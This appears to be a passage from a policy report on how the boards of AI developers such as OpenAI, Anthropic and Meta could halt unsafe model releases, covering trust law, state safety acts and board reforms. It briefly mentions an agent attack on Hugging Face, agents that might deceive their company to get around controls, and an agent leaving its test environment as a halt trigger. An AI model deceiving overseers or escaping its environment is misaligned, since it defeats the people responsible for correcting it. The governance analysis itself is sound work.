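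Almost no cases exist to guide either side. Delaware first ruled on PBC directors' duties in the MPower decision of July 2026, but the stockholders in that case complained only about money. Nobody yet knows how a judge would treat evidence that directors had ignored a danger to the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

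PBC status currently helps directors who want to protect the public more than it helps anyone trying to make them do so. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors accepted Musk's high offer in 2022. Gadinis argued that their duty to stockholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have refused the offer, but no user could have used the PBC statute to stop them from accepting it.

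### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who fail in their duties. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust and has no beneficiaries, so the trust agreement has to name someone else who can sue. According to Morley and colleagues, who helped to draft the agreement, it gives this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows this. They do not specify the size of the stake or the length of time.

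Critics object that the company and its investors, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, can sue the trustees. Suppose the trustees appointed directors who delayed a profitable model for a year. The company could argue that the trustees had neglected profit, because the trust's purpose is to make Anthropic combine its pursuit of profit with its mission. If the trustees instead approved every director the founders liked and never asked about safety, the company would have no reason to sue.

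Letting stockholders sue the trustees is partly sensible, because trustees who choose their own successors need someone to answer to. A lawsuit can only hold the trustees to the existing purpose, while the founders and employees can reportedly overrule them even when they have kept to it. Stockholders who cared about safety might sue lazy trustees, if they met the requirements.

Anthropic's trust agreement makes lawsuits against strict trustees more likely than lawsuits against lax ones. An attorney general could correct this imbalance if the trust were a charity. But it is not a charity like the OpenAI Foundation, so it is doubtful whether Delaware's attorney general could step in. A named outside enforcer with no stake in the company would be better placed to do so.

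The trustees' own powers are easier to enforce. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had validly elected, the trust could go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which decides quickly who is lawfully a director. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same as the holder of its Class N shares. A judge can settle a dispute about a vote by reading the charter and counting the votes, without deciding whether a model is safe. This is a good reason for a safety mandate to include a power over board seats as well as a duty.

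### California's and New York's safety laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The act does not require a board committee or an outside audit.

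The act also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But in most cases an incident qualifies only if somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if its agents deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

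Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that a company broke the law would probably worry its directors more than the fine. Employees who work on serious safety risks can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, but this right does not extend to the public.

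California's act makes a company follow its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the act and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. Under the older policy, OpenAI stops developing any model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it works with outsiders to test models. The new framework leaves out the first commitment and, on the second, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from others. It also applies largely to released models, while the older one covers models used inside the company.

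California can therefore punish OpenAI for breaking the weaker document but largely cannot enforce the stronger one. The act does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could still be penalized for falsely claiming to follow the older policy. OpenAI's safety committee can also insist on the stronger standard itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's act closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. A permanent office could build expertise that an attorney general's lawyers lack, if the state can hire people who understand the models. Members of the public cannot sue under this act either.

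### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 sets higher expectations for boards than either state law, because it calls for an outside auditor and an independent board committee to act on the auditor's reports. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue to enforce it if a company appoints a committee of the chief executive's friends or ignores its auditor.

Meta must keep the privacy committee that the Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2019, and the government can seek penalties if the company disobeys. An AI company could give the accord some of this force by writing the committee's powers into its charter. Changing them would then take a stockholder vote, though at Meta, Zuckerberg could win that vote alone.

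Securities law might also help, because investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against a listed company that misleads the market. Such a company takes a legal risk if it falsely tells investors that its safety auditor is independent. However, investors who sued would have to show that the false statement mattered to them as investors, and any damages would compensate them for losses on their shares.

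## Which changes to board design would close which gap?

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model next week, and two directors believe its safeguards are inadequate but cannot prove that the model will hurt anyone. The table shows what the directors would need to stop the release at each of four companies, assuming each board or committee decides by simple majority.

| Company | Who can stop the release | Votes needed | Who could undo the decision | How soon |
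| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | 4 of 6 | By law, only the board itself; in practice, staff and Microsoft could force its hand | Within days |
| OpenAI now | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | 3 of 5, if the members named in 2024 still serve | Most of the Foundation's board, by changing the committee's members | At its next meeting |
| Anthropic now | The board | 4 of 7 | The founders, if enough employees vote with them | Probably within weeks |
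| Meta | The board | 7 of 12 | Mark Zuckerberg alone, by replacing directors | By the next annual meeting |

OpenAI's 2023 directors never tried to stop a model's release. Toner wrote after stepping down that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", Fortune (2023) reported. Two directors who wanted to block a release would have needed two more votes, because a three-to-three tie would have let it go ahead. If Altman had ignored an order to stop a release, the board could only have dismissed him, and when it did dismiss him in 2023, he was reinstated five days later.

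At OpenAI today, two worried members of the SSC probably need one more vote to hold back a release. If one of five members were absent or had a conflict of interest, the committee could split two against two. Whether the release then went ahead would depend on the committee's unpublished contract with the company.

The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, would need the support of two more directors to stop the model. If the two members succeeded, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust.

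Meta's directors could outvote the chief executive and then lose their seats. At SpaceX, five of nine directors could order a halt, but they could not dismiss Elon Musk if he ignored it.

### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, recruited from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could keep a list of candidates. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits.

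Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but they think the danger justifies it. Finding members may be harder than paying them, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of those experts work for a developer or have invested in one.

The proposal would give the two worried directors a place to raise their concerns but no extra votes, because the full board would still decide. A company could also avoid the requirement by incorporating in another state, and a rule for start-ups would not cover Meta and Google.

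OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, which is a stronger power than the one Fan and Nguyen propose. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, discusses whether the committee will use it. Anthropic could give its safety committee a similar power without changing who sits on its board. If the committee could hold any release for 30 days, Narasimhan and Liddell could hold back a model themselves, and Dario Amodei would need a board majority to overrule them.

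### Work that stops until directors vote to resume

A company can also agree in advance that certain events will stop its work until the directors vote to restart it. On OpenAI's six-member board of 2023, two worried directors would have needed only one ally, because a tie would have kept the work stopped. On a full board of seven, the rule doesn't change the number of votes needed to stop the work, but the chief executive has to bring the directors evidence and persuade them, because the work stays stopped if he tells them nothing.

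OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adopts part of this idea by committing the company to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level. But staff and managers judge whether a model has reached that level, and OpenAI has not described any vote by directors to resume development.

Managers can most easily avoid such a trigger by deciding that a model has not crossed the threshold. The trigger should therefore depend on events that are hard to dispute, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment. If the server crash at OpenAI on 4 July 2026 had been a trigger, the company would have needed the SSC's approval to resume its cyber evaluations, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The SSC's members might have agreed, but they would at least have known about the problem.

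The main drawback is false alarms, since servers can crash for ordinary reasons and a halted training run leaves expensive computers idle. Companies can also abandon a trigger, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. A trigger in the company's charter would be harder to drop, but also harder to correct if it is badly designed.

### Staff and lawyers who answer to the directors

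Helen Toner said in a November 2026 SRF interview, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that OpenAI's old board did not get the information it needed to do its job. With a few employees of its own, the board could have obtained some of it, for example by checking the GPT-4 Turbo story with Jason Kwon. A lawyer could have separated what Mira Murati had seen herself from what she had heard from others.

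A large developer could easily afford staff for its board. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, less than two hours of Anthropic's recent revenue. Mistrust could do more harm than the expense, because managers may tell the board less if they think its staff are building a case against them, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. More people would also have access to secrets that competitors want.

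A chief executive could weaken this reform by lending the directors company employees, who would later return to work for the managers they had investigated. The directors would do better to hire their own staff, paid from a budget that management cannot cut and given a written right to see test results and speak to researchers privately.

No frontier developer has announced such a staff for its safety directors. Anthropic's trustees come closest, since they can request resources and outside reviews. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the SSC's funding, personnel and access to models in figures outsiders can track from year to year. It has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

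Separate lawyers would be most useful when managers and directors might disagree. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. A lawyer working for the SSC could have read the file before the dismissals took effect and told the committee whether the evidence supported OpenAI's reasons. The company could still have dismissed people who leaked secrets.

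### Directors with fewer ties

OpenAI's agreements require two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano now fill those roles. Raising the number to six would give such directors a majority on the Foundation's board of 11. They would not have to judge their own decisions as company directors, but they would know less about the business. OpenAI has narrowed this gap in knowledge by letting Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings without a vote, and it could do the same for others. The change would achieve little, however, if the existing directors gave the additional roles to friends.

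A limit on shareholdings is easier to check. OpenAI could bar members of the SSC from owning shares in its suppliers, business partners or large customers. Adam D'Angelo, if he is still on the committee, would then have to sell his shares in the chipmaker Cerebras or step down. The rule would exclude some people who know the industry well. It would also have to cover indirect holdings, because directors could try to get round it by investing through funds or relatives.

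OpenAI's current rules leave more room for judgement. Not For Private Gain notes that most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, as must every member of its audit, pay and nominating committees. But the board applies its own test of independence, and directors with business ties of their own may judge their colleagues' ties leniently. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no financial stake in the company.

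Having an outside body appoint directors goes further, because the board no longer chooses its own members. Anthropic does this through its trust. The drawback is that nobody supervises the trustees closely, and they can be slow, as Anthropic's were. The founders can also reportedly bypass the trust through the seventh seat.

Anthropic could close that gap by letting the trust fill the seat without anyone's consent. Failing that, it could remove Daniela Amodei from the committee whose consent the trust reportedly needs.

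At Meta, none of these changes would last unless Zuckerberg gave up some control. He could create a special share that let an outside body elect a few directors, and protect that share in the charter from his own votes. He has no obvious reason to do so, so a regulator's order, like the one that protects Meta's privacy committee, is more likely.

### Preparing for the days after a decision

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no successor whom the staff would accept. A board can prepare by keeping an up-to-date choice of emergency successor and asking that person, in general terms, whether they would serve. The candidate should also know enough about the company's safety work to explain a halt to its researchers. No frontier developer has said publicly who would take over if its directors dismissed the chief executive over safety.

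If the directors choose a successor, the chief executive may start to treat that person as a rival. He could also undermine the succession plan by driving out every strong deputy. The directors can reduce this risk by considering at least one outside candidate and by asking why senior people leave.

A public explanation is easier to prepare. Toner said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, which was a clear and defensible reason, but she made the statement that Fortune quoted only after she had left the board. The directors could have had a similar statement ready on the first day, citing two or three incidents that a lawyer had checked and witnesses had agreed to make public.

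Preparing the evidence takes time, and a leak could let the chief executive organise his supporters before the vote. He could also give the staff his account of events before the directors give theirs. The directors would need to have their statement ready when they vote and publish it within minutes. OpenAI's old board did not do this, and no developer has published a procedure for it.

The terms of employees' shares are harder to change. When employees sell shares to investors, as OpenAI's staff were about to do in 2023, a developer could require the buyers to complete the purchase even if the chief executive left. The buyers would probably want a lower price. At a 5 per cent discount, an employee selling $1 million of shares would give up $50,000, but the sale would no longer depend on the chief executive staying.

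No developer has announced share terms of this kind. Anthropic's stock-market listing partly serves the same purpose, since employees can sell their shares to the public once they are free to trade, but it does not protect them if the share price falls after the board dismisses the chief executive. A competitor could also undermine better terms by offering to match employees' pay and replace their lost shares, much as Microsoft promised to match OpenAI employees' pay in 2023.

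Staff may now be more willing to support a halt than they were then. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The signers are a minority of the company's thousands of employees, and signing a petition is easier than giving up money. Still, directors who stopped a release on safety grounds would know that many employees had publicly taken an interest in the pace of development.

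### Can companies govern themselves at all?

Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience at OpenAI that better boards would not be enough. They argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot withstand the pull of profit. "Even with every advantage", they wrote, mechanisms like OpenAI's "will not suffice" (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they stood by Altman's dismissal. They cited his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as evidence that things had got worse.

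Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They relied on the WilmerHale review to reject Toner and McCauley's account of events at OpenAI, and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation, and said that OpenAI had discussed it with governments.

The reply from the directors who joined when Altman returned defended him more than self-governance. He had good reason to be open with them, so their experience is weak evidence of how he had treated the old board. It also doesn't show what they could do if he stopped being open. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus doubted that the reply was written in good faith. He thought the old directors had shown good faith by letting Altman return when the alternative was the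 end of the company.

Toner and McCauley also overstated their case. Their board had unusual legal authority, but it lacked good information, a successor the staff would accept and a prepared explanation. Its failure shows that legal authority was not enough, but not how a board with better information and preparation would have done.

Some critics think Altman would get round any structure. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that he builds structures that constrain him "on paper" and later manoeuvres around them. Although this is one former employee's opinion, it is a reason to prefer limits that Altman cannot change without someone else's agreement, such as the Foundation's promises to California.

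By November 2026 Toner was asking for outside controls rather than better boards. When SRF asked who controls the big AI companies, she answered that hardly anyone does. She wanted the companies to disclose what they did, how they made decisions and what risks they saw. She also wanted independent auditors to test their systems and check whether the companies did what they claimed.

Outside audits and public disclosure would both help directors. An auditor could have told OpenAI's old board which models had passed a safety review, and public disclosure would have made it easier for the board to explain why it dismissed the chief executive. But an auditor who finds a problem usually cannot stop a lawful release, so someone with authority inside the company still has to act on the finding.

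### What if a rival goes ahead?

The chief executive in the example might tell the two directors that a less careful competitor is about to release a similar model, so a delay would give the competitor the lead without making the public any safer. Anthropic makes a related argument to investors. According to Mowshowitz, its registration statement treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to improve AI.

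The objection that a pause lets competitors get ahead is strong against a long pause by one company, but much weaker against a two-week delay to repair a known fault. So short a delay will seldom decide who leads the industry. The directors should therefore ask the chief executive how long the repair will take and how close the competitor is, and they need someone else to check the answers.

The objection also assumes that rivals will move at the same speed whatever the company does. Toner told SRF that ChatGPT's release put companies such as Google under pressure, and that they skipped internal safety procedures to release similar products quickly. If she is right, a leading company that delays a release can give its competitors time to be more careful. But a competitor close behind might use the time to overtake it.

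OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and start helping it. OpenAI's agreements with the states require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to explain how it would carry it out. The directors would have to decide, for example, whether Anthropic qualifies and who judges how close it is to building AGI.

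The promise does not help if the rival is careless. In that case, a board could agree to delay on the condition that other developers accept the same limit, or it could ask governments to impose one. The board could still stop its own model if the danger came from a fault that the rival's model did not share.

### What if the directors are wrong?

The two worried directors might also be mistaken. OpenAI's old board relied on accusations which Ilya Sutskever had not checked, and a committee could misread a safety test just as easily. A court would be unlikely to correct the mistake. A needless delay can also hurt the public, for instance if the model would have helped engineers find security flaws before attackers did.

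One safeguard is to make a halt expire after 30 days unless the directors renew it and give written reasons. The chief executive would then know when he could present new evidence, and outside evaluators would have time to give a second opinion. But the chief executive might wait for the deadline instead of fixing the problem, so the directors would need the right to renew the halt as often as the evidence justified.

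Dismissing a chief executive is harder to undo than delaying a model. A company can release a delayed model a month later, but it may never recover the researchers who leave with the chief executive. If a few directors can delay a release while they investigate, they have less reason to dismiss anyone before they have checked the evidence.
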